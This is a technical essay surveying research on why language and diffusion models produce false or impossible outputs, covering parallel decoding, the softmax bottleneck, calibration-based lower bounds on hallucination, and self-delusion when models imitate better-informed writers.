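In a test with five unrelated trivia questions per prompt, LLaDA answered 52.1% correctly in 66 steps with DAPD, compared with 52.6% in 256 steps when it filled one token at a time. This test suits DAPD because answers to unrelated questions don't depend on each other. Results on ParallelBench were mixed. The table compares DAPD with three methods that rely mainly on the model's confidence in each token.

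| ParallelBench tasks | DAPD | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Building sentences from given words | 88.2 | 77.7–78.2 |
| Paraphrasing and summarising | 59.2 | 60.4–60.7 |
| Editing queues of 15 people | 55.3 | 55.9–59.8 |
| Number and symbol puzzles | 27.3 | 28.6–30.1 |

Once half the blanks are filled, DAPD also uses a confidence threshold of 0.9, which may partly explain the weak queue results. In a queue of 15 with one random replacement, each person has a 93% chance of staying, which is above that threshold.

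Soft tokens instead let the blanks influence each other before the program fills them. Normally, every blank enters the next step as the same marker. A soft token mixes this marker with the network's internal representations of the most likely candidates for that blank, so the other blanks can adjust to them. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) presents a version that works without further training. The next table shows the share of programming problems that Dream solved on the HumanEval benchmark.

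| Tokens per step | Ordinary parallel decoding | With soft tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.7% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 17.7% | 32.3% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 14.0% |

Most other gains were smaller, and LLaDA's accuracy on school maths at eight tokens per step stayed at 36.8%. Even with soft tokens, Dream at eight tokens per step solved only 24% of the programming problems that it could solve when generating one token at a time.

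Kawamura and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that allows two answers, "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars". With ordinary parallel decoding, the model's most probable pair was "Harry Wars", a ranking that exact marginals could not produce. If "Harry Potter" has a probability of $a$, then "Harry" and "Potter" each have a marginal of $a$, while "Star" and "Wars" each have $1-a$. A real title therefore ranks first unless $a$ is 0.5, in which case all four pairs tie. For "Harry Wars" to rank first, the model must give "Harry" more probability than "Star" but "Wars" more than "Potter", so its marginals are inconsistent. The city example doesn't depend on such an error, because "New" collects probability from two answers.

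Even with exact marginals, sampling each position independently would produce "Harry Wars" or "Star Potter" up to half the time. Soft tokens reduce this by moving both positions towards the same title. The model still makes its final prediction for each position separately, so it can rule out mixed titles only by committing almost entirely to one title. This makes the output more coherent, but the probabilities no longer match how often each title is the answer.

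A third approach is to fill the blanks quickly and correct the result afterwards. Ren and colleagues trained a LLaDA model to replace, delete and insert tokens in its own finished drafts. With one-eighth of the usual steps, editing raised its accuracy from 30.2% to 63.8% on school maths and from 13.4% to 25.0% on programming problems. The standard LLaDA model scored 50.3% on maths with the same number of steps, so the low starting point exaggerates the maths gain. With all the usual steps, the edited answers reached 84.8% and 57.9%, so editing recovers only part of the accuracy lost by using fewer steps.

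Zhou, Hu and Huang got a much larger improvement in a different kind of test. In *DOS* (2026), they raised LLaDA's accuracy on school maths from 31.7% to 84.3% by first filling the blanks that attend most to the text already present. But both figures come from filling one token at a time, so they show the effect of order, not a fix for the problems of parallel decoding. If the model's predictions were exact, the order would not change the distribution of sampled answers. Kim and colleagues found that LLaDA often ends its answers too early when it can fill blanks anywhere in the text, and much of the improvement may come from avoiding this.

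### When one softmax can't favour two words

A model that predicts one token at a time can still fail to represent the mixture, because it computes every word's score from the same list of numbers for the context, $h$. Each word also has its own list, $w$, and its score is the dot product $h\cdot w$, the sum of the products of matching entries. Changing $h$ to raise the scores of two words can therefore also raise the scores of other words.

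Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, use a sentence about a jester who must choose whether to bow first to "the woman or the king". The next word should be "woman" or "king". But the difference between the lists for "king" and "queen" is often close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". If the two differences are equal, then

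$$w_{\text{king}} + w_{\text{woman}} = w_{\text{queen}} + w_{\text{man}}$$

The scores must then satisfy the same equation for every context. The softmax turns these sums of scores into products of probabilities, so

$$p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman}) = p(\text{queen})\,p(\text{man})$$

"King" and "woman" therefore can't both be more probable than both of the other words. If the true answer is "king" half the time and "woman" half the time, the model minimizes log loss by giving each of the four words a probability of 0.25. Sampling then produces "queen" or "man" half the time, although neither is ever the answer. More training data would not help, because no value of $h$ gives a lower loss.

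In real models the equation holds only approximately, so the restriction is looser. Chang and McCallum illustrate GPT-2's behaviour with probabilities of 0.70 for "king", 0.15 for "queen" and only 0.05 for "woman". They tested the effect by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 on sentences that allowed two answers, while keeping the word lists fixed. One test sentence mentions trips to Paris and Germany and ends just before naming the writer's favourite. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.893 and ranked "France" (0.045), which the sentence never mentions, above "Germany" (0.033).

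The remedy is to compute several softmaxes, each from its own version of $h$, and average their probabilities with weights that depend on the context. The last layer then contains a small mixture of sources. An extended version assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.544, "Germany" 0.389 and "France" 0.064. On pairs like "king" and "woman", the standard version with three softmaxes reduced the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of 2.30 equally likely words to 1.75. On pairs like "king" and "queen", where the geometry is less of an obstacle, the uncertainty fell only from 2.11 to 1.87.

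The effect on everyday text was much smaller. On a large collection of web pages, the extended version reduced the small GPT-2's figure from 18.72 to 18.29. Chang and McCallum suggest that this limit could cause some hallucinations. Their results support this for certain ambiguous sentences, but the small gain on web text gives little reason to think the limit causes many hallucinations. They also prove that a longer $h$ doesn't help if the exact equation still holds between the words' lists.

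### Images between two modes

Image generators can also produce things that never occur in their training data, such as hands with six fingers. Most of them are diffusion models, but unlike LLaDA, they start with random noise and remove it over many small steps. The network is trained with squared error to predict the noise that was added to a picture. This amounts to predicting the mean of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one.

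That mean may not look like any real picture, but the program only uses it to remove a little noise before making a new prediction. If the predictions are exact and the steps are small enough, the process produces real pictures with the right frequencies. Predicting the mean therefore doesn't explain impossible images by itself.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) looked for this cause in a model trained on single numbers instead of pictures, in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. The training numbers formed tight clusters, or modes, around 1, 2 and 3. The model generated mostly numbers from these clusters, but a few fell in the gaps between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. They call this mode interpolation. It became rarer with more training data, wider gaps or more denoising steps.

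The cause appears to be that the best prediction changes abruptly. Suppose the clean number is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noisy number is 1.45, the best prediction under squared error is 1.007, but at 1.55 it is 1.993. A network that learns a gentler slope predicts values well inside the gap between 1 and 2, and some samples end up there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's predictions with the exact ones, they saw no interpolated samples. This is strong evidence that the network's smoothing causes them, rather than squared error itself.

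They found similar errors in a model trained on simple pictures that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the pictures it generated had two copies of the same shape. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands also produced some hands with missing or extra fingers. The explanation is less certain in these cases because the exact predictions aren't available for comparison. For the shapes, it is based on a map of the network's internal representations, where pictures with two squares lie between those with a square in one place and those with a square in the other.

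Only part of this applies to language models. A network of either kind may be unable to switch sharply between sources and may blend them instead. But while a blend of 1 and 2 can be a number between them, no token lies halfway between "Paris" and "Germany", so averaging under log loss gives each word a probability rather than creating a third. The closest parallel in text is the jester's sentence, where the best $h$ for "king" and "woman" lies between those words' lists, as do the lists for "queen" and "man".

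## Facts the training data cannot settle

A model can invent a birthday without combining parts of different answers. If the training data doesn't contain the date, the hidden variable is the true state of the world, and averaging over the possible worlds gives each of 365 dates about the same probability. In each world, an accurate biography would give a single date, so each target has zero entropy. The unavoidable loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats, comes entirely from not knowing which world is real.

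Only one of these worlds exists, so the training data contains no examples from the others, but it does contain many people. Each time a new name comes up in training, the network has to predict the date before learning it. Over thousands of new names, spreading probability evenly over the possible dates gives the lowest loss. The network can therefore learn the average over worlds from people it can't yet tell apart.

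DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which look like draws from this spread. Three such draws would all be wrong about 99% of the time, and would all differ from one another about as often. But three replies are too few to establish the distribution they came from, and DeepSeek-V3 had gone through post-training, which can change the probabilities.

There are far more ways to get a title wrong than a date. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 gave three different wrong titles and the wrong years 2002, 2005 and 2007. Only GPT-4o named the right university.

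### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) turned this argument into a lower bound on a base model's error rate. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which the rest of the training data does not settle, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. It does not cover systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from rules.

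Kalai and Vempala assume conditions that favour the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt that might mislead it. They also assume that false statements far outnumber true ones, and that the training data gives no reason to believe one unseen statement more than another.

In a simplified example, real text is a stream of short notes, each giving the correct birthday of one person picked at random from a million. The training data consists of 1.61 million of these notes. On average, 200,000 people don't appear in it, 322,000 appear once and 478,000 appear more often. The next note therefore has a 20% chance of being about someone who isn't in the training data. This 20% is the missing mass, the share of real text that states facts absent from the training data.

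The people who appear only once in the collection give a good estimate of how often the next note will be about someone absent from it. If you remove one note, the remaining notes still cover the same person unless that person appeared only once. Notes about such people make up 322,000 of the 1.61 million, so 20% of the notes cover someone whom no other note covers. The next note should be about a new person roughly as often. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, who devised it, and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ notes, whatever the distribution of the facts.

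The theorem also requires the model to be calibrated. Calibration is defined by dividing all possible statements into groups, where the model gives every statement in a group about the same probability. The model is calibrated if its total probability for each group equals that group's share of real text. This doesn't require the model to distinguish true statements from false ones within a group.

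Under these assumptions, a calibrated model gives about 20% of its probability to statements it hasn't seen. Few of them are true, and the model can't pick those out, so almost all of the 20% goes to false statements. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - m - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, and $m$ is the miscalibration, the amount of probability the model would have to move to become calibrated. $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false statements, and $n$ is the number of documents.

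This version of the bound gives no information about birthdays. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which is larger than $s$. The bound is informative for facts with a huge number of plausible alternatives, such as what someone ate for lunch. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues replaces 300/364 with 2/364, which makes the bound informative for birthdays too.

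In that paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. In the example with a million people, the errors are about the 200,000 who never appear, while a model with a good memory could correctly recall the birthdays of all 322,000 who appear once. The 20% that appear once is a share of notes rather than people, since people who appear once make up 40% of those who appear at all.

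Kalai and Vempala describe a crude program that repeats known facts 80% of the time and picks an unseen statement at random the other 20%. At most 20% of its statements are false, and it is almost perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't guarantee an error rate much higher than 20% in this case.

The theorem doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication at the time. Real publications tend to appear in several places, including CVs, university pages and indexes, so few of them should be facts that occur only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because they lack the capacity to store so many details. If so, a different architecture or access to a database could help, even if the database held only the training data.

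### The "Is it valid?" test

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to prompts, to text that sometimes contains "I don't know", and to errors other than arbitrary facts. They did this by comparing a model that generates statements with a classifier that labels them valid or false.

Half of the statements in the classifier's test come from real text, which contains no errors. The other half are a random selection from all plausible false statements. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. For every model,

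$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The table explains the symbols, and its last column applies them to the million people. The model in this example mentions each person equally often. It has memorised the birthdays of the 800,000 people in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for everyone else.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
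|---|---|---|
| $V$ | Valid statements, including "I don't know" for each person | 2 million |
| $E$ | Plausible false statements | 364 million |
| err | Total probability the model gives to false statements | 19.9% |
| $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | Share of the "Is it valid?" test it gets wrong | 10% |
| $\delta$ | Gap between the model's total probability for the statements it labels valid and their share of real text | 0 |

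The model gives each true statement about a known person a probability of one in a million, well above the threshold of one in 364 million. It gives every date for an absent person a probability of one in 365 million, just below the threshold. The model therefore rejects the true birthdays of all 200,000 absent people, which make up 20% of real text and 10% of the test. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 0.2 − 2/364 = 19.5%, close to the actual 19.9%.

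The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately. One kind is labeling a false statement valid. Each such statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

The other mistakes are valid statements that the model rejects. Their share of real text is twice their share of the test. The model's total probability for everything it rejects differs from their share of real text by exactly $\delta$. At most $|V|/|E|$ of this probability is on valid statements, because the model rejects at most $|V|$ of them and gives each rejected statement a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be on false statements.

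For arbitrary facts in answer to prompts, Kalai and colleagues derive

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

with a probability of at least 99%. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. With 1.61 million notes, a calibrated model has a guaranteed error rate of only 9.9%, because the third term is still large. With a hundred times as many people and notes, the figure is 18.3%. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient calibrated learner whose error rate would be at most 21.0% in the smaller example.

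The first inequality also covers errors on questions that the training data does settle. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably got such questions right by spelling the word out. Spelling likely helps partly because models receive words as tokens rather than letters, but reasoning would not reveal a birthday that the training data doesn't include.

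The theorem doesn't cover ambiguous questions, because it defines an error by the prompt and answer alone. The right emergency number, for example, depends on which country the user is in, and the prompt may not include that. Kalai and colleagues say a later version could add this kind of hidden context.

### Why log loss keeps $\delta$ small

The inequality is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and the rescaling argument for calibration shows that log loss pushes it in that direction. Let $A$ be the set of statements that the model labels valid, $\hat p(A)$ the model's total probability for them and $p(A)$ their share of real text. When the probabilities of the statements in $A$ are scaled by a factor $s$, the log loss becomes

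$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\big(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\big)$$

The second term is the reduction in loss from raising the probabilities of the statements in $A$, and the third is the increase in loss from rescaling. The slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$, which has absolute value $\delta$, so changing $s$ slightly can lower the loss whenever $\hat p(A)$ and $p(A)$ differ.

Suppose a model gives the statements in $A$ a total probability of 0.9, but they make up only 0.8 of real text. The best correction multiplies their probabilities by 4/9 and then renormalizes all the probabilities, which lowers the loss by 0.044 nats per statement. Training should find an improvement this large if the network can represent it, and the improvement requires no new facts.

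This argument is about loss on new text. A program that reprints the training notes in the right proportions has the lowest possible loss on those notes, but it gives no probability to the people absent from them, who account for 20% of new notes. For a real network, a small $\delta$ therefore depends on training loss staying close to the loss on new text, which tends to happen when the model is trained on most documents only once.

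### What happens when a model avoids the errors

The next table compares five ways of treating the 200,000 absent people. The last column shows how much more log loss each has on new notes than a perfect predictor.

| Model | Error rate | $\delta$ | Lower bound on errors | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability over all 365 dates | 19.9% | 0 | 19.5% | 1.18 nats |
| Always gives one date per absent person | 19.9% | 0.199 | None | Infinite |
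| Answers "I don't know" for absent people | 0 | 0.2 | None | Infinite |
| Writes only about people it has seen | 0 | 0.2 | None | Infinite |
| Has somehow learned every birthday | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

Models fabricate because their training data is finite. Log loss alone can't be the cause, because the model in the last row, which matches the true distribution of text, has the lowest log loss and makes no errors. But log loss does determine what a model does about facts missing from its data. Of the four models that lack the birthdays, the one that guesses evenly has the lowest log loss. Abstaining gives an infinite loss here because the notes never contain "I don't know".

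Adding abstentions to the training text would make that loss finite, but it wouldn't teach the model to abstain in the right cases. Suppose 30% of the notes about similar people said "I don't know". When asked about someone absent from the training data, a calibrated model would then abstain 30% of the time and make up a date the other 70%. It would match how often the writers abstained, although their reasons had nothing to do with the gaps in its training data.

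Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put more weight on these points in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version in *Nature*. They state that a perfect predictor trained on infinite error-free data would produce no falsehoods, and that their analysis concerns large but finite datasets. They also reject the idea that cleaning up the data and adding abstentions would solve most of the problem. The theorem is the same, but to support the claim that $\delta$ is small, they now cite earlier work on calibration in the main text, including experiments with pretrained models. Much of the paper is about benchmarks that reward guessing, which affect later stages of training.

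The revised paper also concludes that models which have learned not to hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated". This is correct for $\delta$ but misleading for calibration in general. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between failing to match a given distribution and expressing confidence that doesn't reflect correctness. The abstaining model fails only in the first way, because its output doesn't match the distribution of the notes, but it is right whenever it gives a date and makes clear when it has no answer.

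The theorem doesn't make fabrication inevitable for chatbots. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly.

### Validity and breadth

The second model in the table has a large $\delta$ and still makes as many errors as the first. Greedy decoding has the same effect when it turns a nearly even distribution over dates into one fixed date. Giving up calibration is therefore not enough to avoid errors.

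Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a general version of this. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are rare and that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, but don't require calibration. Let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of unseen ones. Any unseen statement is then true with probability at most $K/|U|$, so the chance that a model that innovates gives some probability to a falsehood is at least $1 - K/|U|$.

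If at most one in a thousand unseen statements is true, there is a 95% chance that at least 98% of the probability a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. A model that spreads this probability widely puts most of it on false statements because most unseen statements are false. If the model concentrates it on one unseen statement, that statement is probably false too, because the model has no basis for picking out a true one.

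The result depends heavily on unseen statements being equally likely to be true. A model that has learned arithmetic can assign a probability near 1 to the correct answer to a sum that appears nowhere in its training data. Das and Srivastava's framework counts a statement as a fact only if it can occur in the source of the training text, so it has no notion of a statement being true by the rules of arithmetic. Their theorem is therefore convincing for birthdays but not for every new statement a model writes.

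Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study the same conflict without assuming that facts are arbitrary. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, they consider a learner that sees only valid strings from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its mistakes. Das and Srivastava recall a classic result that such a learner can't in general work out which language it is seeing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can still reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid.

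Avoiding false statements can reduce a model's breadth, the range of true statements it can produce. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2025) studies this trade-off. As Kalai and colleagues summarise this line of work, for many classes of languages a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. The table shows a simple version of each outcome. The model that spreads its probability can state any true birthday but also states many false ones, while the model that writes only about people it has seen makes no errors but never covers the other 200,000.

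These results suggest that replacing log loss with another objective would not remove the conflict. But they are about what is possible in principle and don't predict how often a particular model will be wrong.

### Can enough data make the errors negligible?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) also concludes that language models cannot avoid all errors, but from the theory of computation. Every language model is a computer program, and all programs can be listed. One can then define the correct answers so that every program on the list is wrong infinitely often. The conclusion holds for any training data and any architecture.

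Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept this result in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, but argue that it has little practical importance. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked, so a model can get all of them wrong and still almost never make an error in use. They prove that good enough training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of an error as small as desired, given some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

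This is a good answer to the argument from computation, but it doesn't conflict with the bound on rare facts. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how the right answers relate to the questions. In the worst case, the answers to some questions reveal nothing about the answers to others, so the training data would have to cover nearly everything people ask. For birthdays, the missing mass would have to be close to zero.

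Kalai and Vempala take the training data and the real world to have the same distribution, and the gap comes only from the training sample being finite. Their result has been inaccurately set aside as a case where the two distributions differ.

How quickly more data would close this gap depends on how evenly text covers the facts. In the example, all million people are equally likely to come up, so the missing mass falls fast, from 20% at 1.61 notes per person to 1% at 4.6 and 0.1% at 6.9. Real text covers some people constantly and others hardly ever. Kalai and Vempala note that in collections with this kind of skew, a constant fraction of the different items often appears exactly once, even as the collection grows. The missing mass depends on the number of once-only items relative to the whole collection, which usually grows faster than the number of different items. So the missing mass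 can still shrink, but perhaps much more slowly than in the example. Cao and colleagues found a similar problem with rare words, which keep turning up however much prose a model has seen.

### Experiments that vary repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Each fact was a film entry from the database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on samples of 10,000 entries. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated entries that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

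The trend agrees with the theorem. At the highest share of once-only facts, a calibrated model would have made errors close to 100% of the time. These models had an error rate of 50%, which doesn't violate the bound because they became less well calibrated as the share increased.

The errors arise differently from an invented birthday, though. A bigram model can only join items it has seen next to each other, so every false entry combines parts of real ones, such as one film's genre followed by another film's year. Samples with more repetition also contain fewer different films, so there are fewer ways to combine them wrongly. This could produce much of the trend even if missing facts played no part.

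Das and Srivastava trained similar models, which chose each word based on the previous one to six words, on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely followed the share that people or language models judged not to be reviews. But the judges only decided whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured how often the models produced nonsense, not how often they made false statements of fact.

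Miao and Kearns also changed calibration while holding fixed the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. They gave a small part of the data extra weight by repeating it, which made the models overconfident about those examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. They tested bigram models and larger language models fine-tuned on biographies, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations.

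This is the best experimental evidence here that calibration itself contributes to the errors. Miao and Kearns explain that the extra weight moves probability towards facts the model has learned well. The model then behaves a little more like the model that writes only about people in its training data. This doesn't help a user who asks for the birthday of someone missing from that data, because repeating other people's birthdays doesn't supply the one the user wants.

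## Imitating writers who know more than the model

A model that has to guess a birthday rarely words its answer as a guess, because the writers it learned from rarely guess. Biographers usually look a date up and leave it out if they can't find it, so they state birthdays as fact and rarely write that they don't know one.

### Confident wording, uncertain facts

A model trained on log loss averages the wording of answers as well as the facts in them. Suppose each of the 365 possible birthdays is a separate source, and in every source 97% of writers state the date flatly and 3% write that it is unknown. The probability of a flat statement is 0.97 in every source, so the average is also 0.97, however the sources are weighted. But the sources disagree about the date. Each date gets its probability from only one source, so with equal weights that probability is 0.97/365, or about 0.27%.

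Almost all of the uncertainty is therefore in the date. Choosing between the two forms contributes 0.13 nats of entropy, and choosing the date contributes 5.72. A reader who gets one sampled answer can't see this, because a date with a probability of 0.27% looks the same as one with a probability of 99%.

Word order adds to the problem. In "She was born on 3 July", the words "born on" commit the sentence to a date before the date appears. Nearly every source follows those words with a date, so once the model has written them, it puts most of its probability on dates, even if each one is unlikely to be right.

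This is consistent with the finding that log loss favours calibration. A probability of 0.27% for each date is about right, but the wording is overconfident because it reflects how often writers were unsure, which can be very different from how often the model is wrong.

### Guessing what the writer knew

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) credits Leo Gao (2021) and several later writers with the idea that imitation can teach a model to fabricate. Gao's argument is about behaviour cloning, which is training a model to give high probability to whatever human demonstrators did. Demonstrators often act on information that isn't in the model's input, so the model learns a mixture of the actions they took given different information. Sampling from that mixture amounts to guessing the missing information and then acting as confidently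 as someone who had observed it.

Suppose a model learns from the chats of a shop's support staff, who can see each order on a screen. The staff ask the customer for more details in 5% of chats and give a delivery date in the rest. The model can't see the orders, but it also learns to ask for details in 5% of chats. In the other 95%, it gives a delivery date as if it had checked.

The developers could try to put everything the staff saw into the model's input. But if they forget something, the model will fill it in with a guess without indicating that anything was missing, and the transcript will look normal.

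The opposite problem occurs when the model has more information than the writers it imitates. It then generates unnecessary questions, or "I don't know" when it could have given an answer. This is usually less dangerous, but it wastes effort and makes the model look less capable than it is.

Both problems can occur on the same set of questions. Suppose writers know 90% of the answers and say "I don't know" to the rest, while the model knows 50%. If whether the model knows an answer is independent of whether the writers know it, and the model can't tell what the writers knew, a perfect imitator behaves as follows.

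| | Writers know | Writers don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows | Right answer: 45% | Unnecessary "I don't know": 5% |
| Model doesn't know | Confident guess: 45% | Appropriate "I don't know": 5% |

The model should abstain on half the questions, but it abstains on 10%, and half of those abstentions are unnecessary. The example assumes that what writers know is independent of what the model knows, which makes the result worse than it would be with real text. Like the model, real writers tend to know less about obscure people, so their hedging gives the model some indication of which questions are hard.

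The missing information can also be the result of a calculation. For example, a human demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic will seldom use a calculator if each use carries a small penalty. A model trained to imitate the demonstrator will use the calculator just as seldom, even if it sees the same numbers but is worse at arithmetic.

### When a guess becomes evidence

A guess also affects the text that follows it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call the result a self-delusion and explain it with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

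In these records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A model that predicts this is correct about the expert. When the model chooses a box itself, it picks box 1 with a probability of 0.5, which is as good as any other choice. It then has to predict the contents. Every record in which someone opened box 1 ends with a prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%.

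The expert's choice is evidence about the prize because the location of the prize caused the choice. The model's choice had no such cause. Conditioning on an action means updating on it as evidence, as if the expert had taken it. Intervening means treating the action as set from outside, written $do(a)$. If $\theta$ is the location of the prize, $a$ the chosen box and $o$ what was inside, the two updates are

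$$P(\theta\mid a,o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The second formula leaves out $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would choose box $a$ if the prize were at $\theta$. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from its own choice of box. Before the model opens the box, the probability that the prize is inside is 1 under conditioning and 0.5 under intervention.

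The same thing happens with a made-up birthday. Once the model has written "3 July", the probability it assigns to that date rises to nearly 1, as it would if a biographer had written it. If the text later mentions a star sign, it will be Cancer. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and picks "Maxwell" at random. It may then write the rest of its answer as if Maxwell were certainly the author.

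This updating also keeps a text consistent, as in the articles about the mill fire. A model that treated its own "3 July" as an intervention would stay uncertain about the date, and its next paragraph might give a different date or correct the first one. Treating the guess as an intervention stops it from raising the model's confidence, but doesn't lead the model to mark the date as a guess.

*Shaking the foundations* shows how self-delusion can lead to poor choices in a repeated gambling task. A row of levers paid out at different rates, and the model imitated an imperfect expert who knew which lever was best. The researchers did three runs of twenty rounds with each kind of update. With conditioning, the model chose an inferior lever in 19 of the 20 rounds of one run, although it paid out only five times. In a second run it mostly chose another inferior lever, and in the third it found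 the best one. With intervening, the model tried several levers in all three runs and then mostly chose the best one. These six short runs are only an illustration of how a model's early choices can outweigh the results of those choices.

In a conversation, the two updates differ little if the user's messages reveal the hidden information. They differ most when the messages are ambiguous and the model can't find out more. Retraining a model on text it wrote can make the problem worse, because its guesses become training data.

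### Learning from the model's own attempts

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching. The model first predicts what the expert would do, then samples its own action from that prediction. The expert then reveals the action they would have taken, and log loss scores the model's prediction against it. But the model's own action stays in the history, so the model must condition its next prediction on that action. In the box game, the model would open boxes itself and find a frog half the time. Ordinary log loss on the contents would then teach it to predict a prize with probability 0.5.

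With birthdays, the model would write a date, and an expert who knew the right one would continue the text from there. If the model knew nothing about the person, the expert would almost always start by correcting the date. The model could therefore learn that the dates it writes for such people are usually wrong.

Recorded demonstrations can't replace this expert. If the model opens box 1 and the expert in the recording opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after opening box 1. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place in that recording. *Shaking the foundations* points out that a larger collection of recordings has the same problem, since hidden information influenced every choice in it.

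Douglas and colleagues tested a version that needs feedback on results but no expert. In their game, a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. The correct settings for the first ten switches are the same in every game, while those for the last five vary. The researchers first trained a small transformer on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so it learned that the padlock opens after the expected number of moves. They then trained it further on its own games, with the failures labelled.

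| Training | Error in predicting whether the padlock opens | Padlocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | Not reported | 0.05% |

The error is a divergence between the model's probability of success and the true probability. This error fell by almost 90%, while the success rate hardly changed. From practice, the model could learn that it often failed, but it couldn't learn a random code.

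The same paper describes a related fault, predictor-policy incoherence. The hidden variable here is the skill of the player whose moves the model predicts. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and someone then asks it for the first move of a winning game.

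A random player wins half the time after starting with a heart, but only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond, because the next two cards must also be diamonds. Two thirds of the winning games therefore start with a heart, so the model chooses a heart with probability 2/3. But a diamond is the best opening for the model, because it would go on to choose two more and always win. It usually chooses a heart instead because the players in its data most often failed to follow a diamond with two more.

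Training on the model's own winning games removes this fault. A diamond opening now always wins and a heart opening wins half the time, so keeping only the wins doubles the odds of a diamond opening in each round of training. The probability of a diamond opening rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and the chance of winning rises from 67% to 75%, then 83%, then 90%. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to the best strategy in any finite game of this general kind, as long as the model starts by giving every move some probability.

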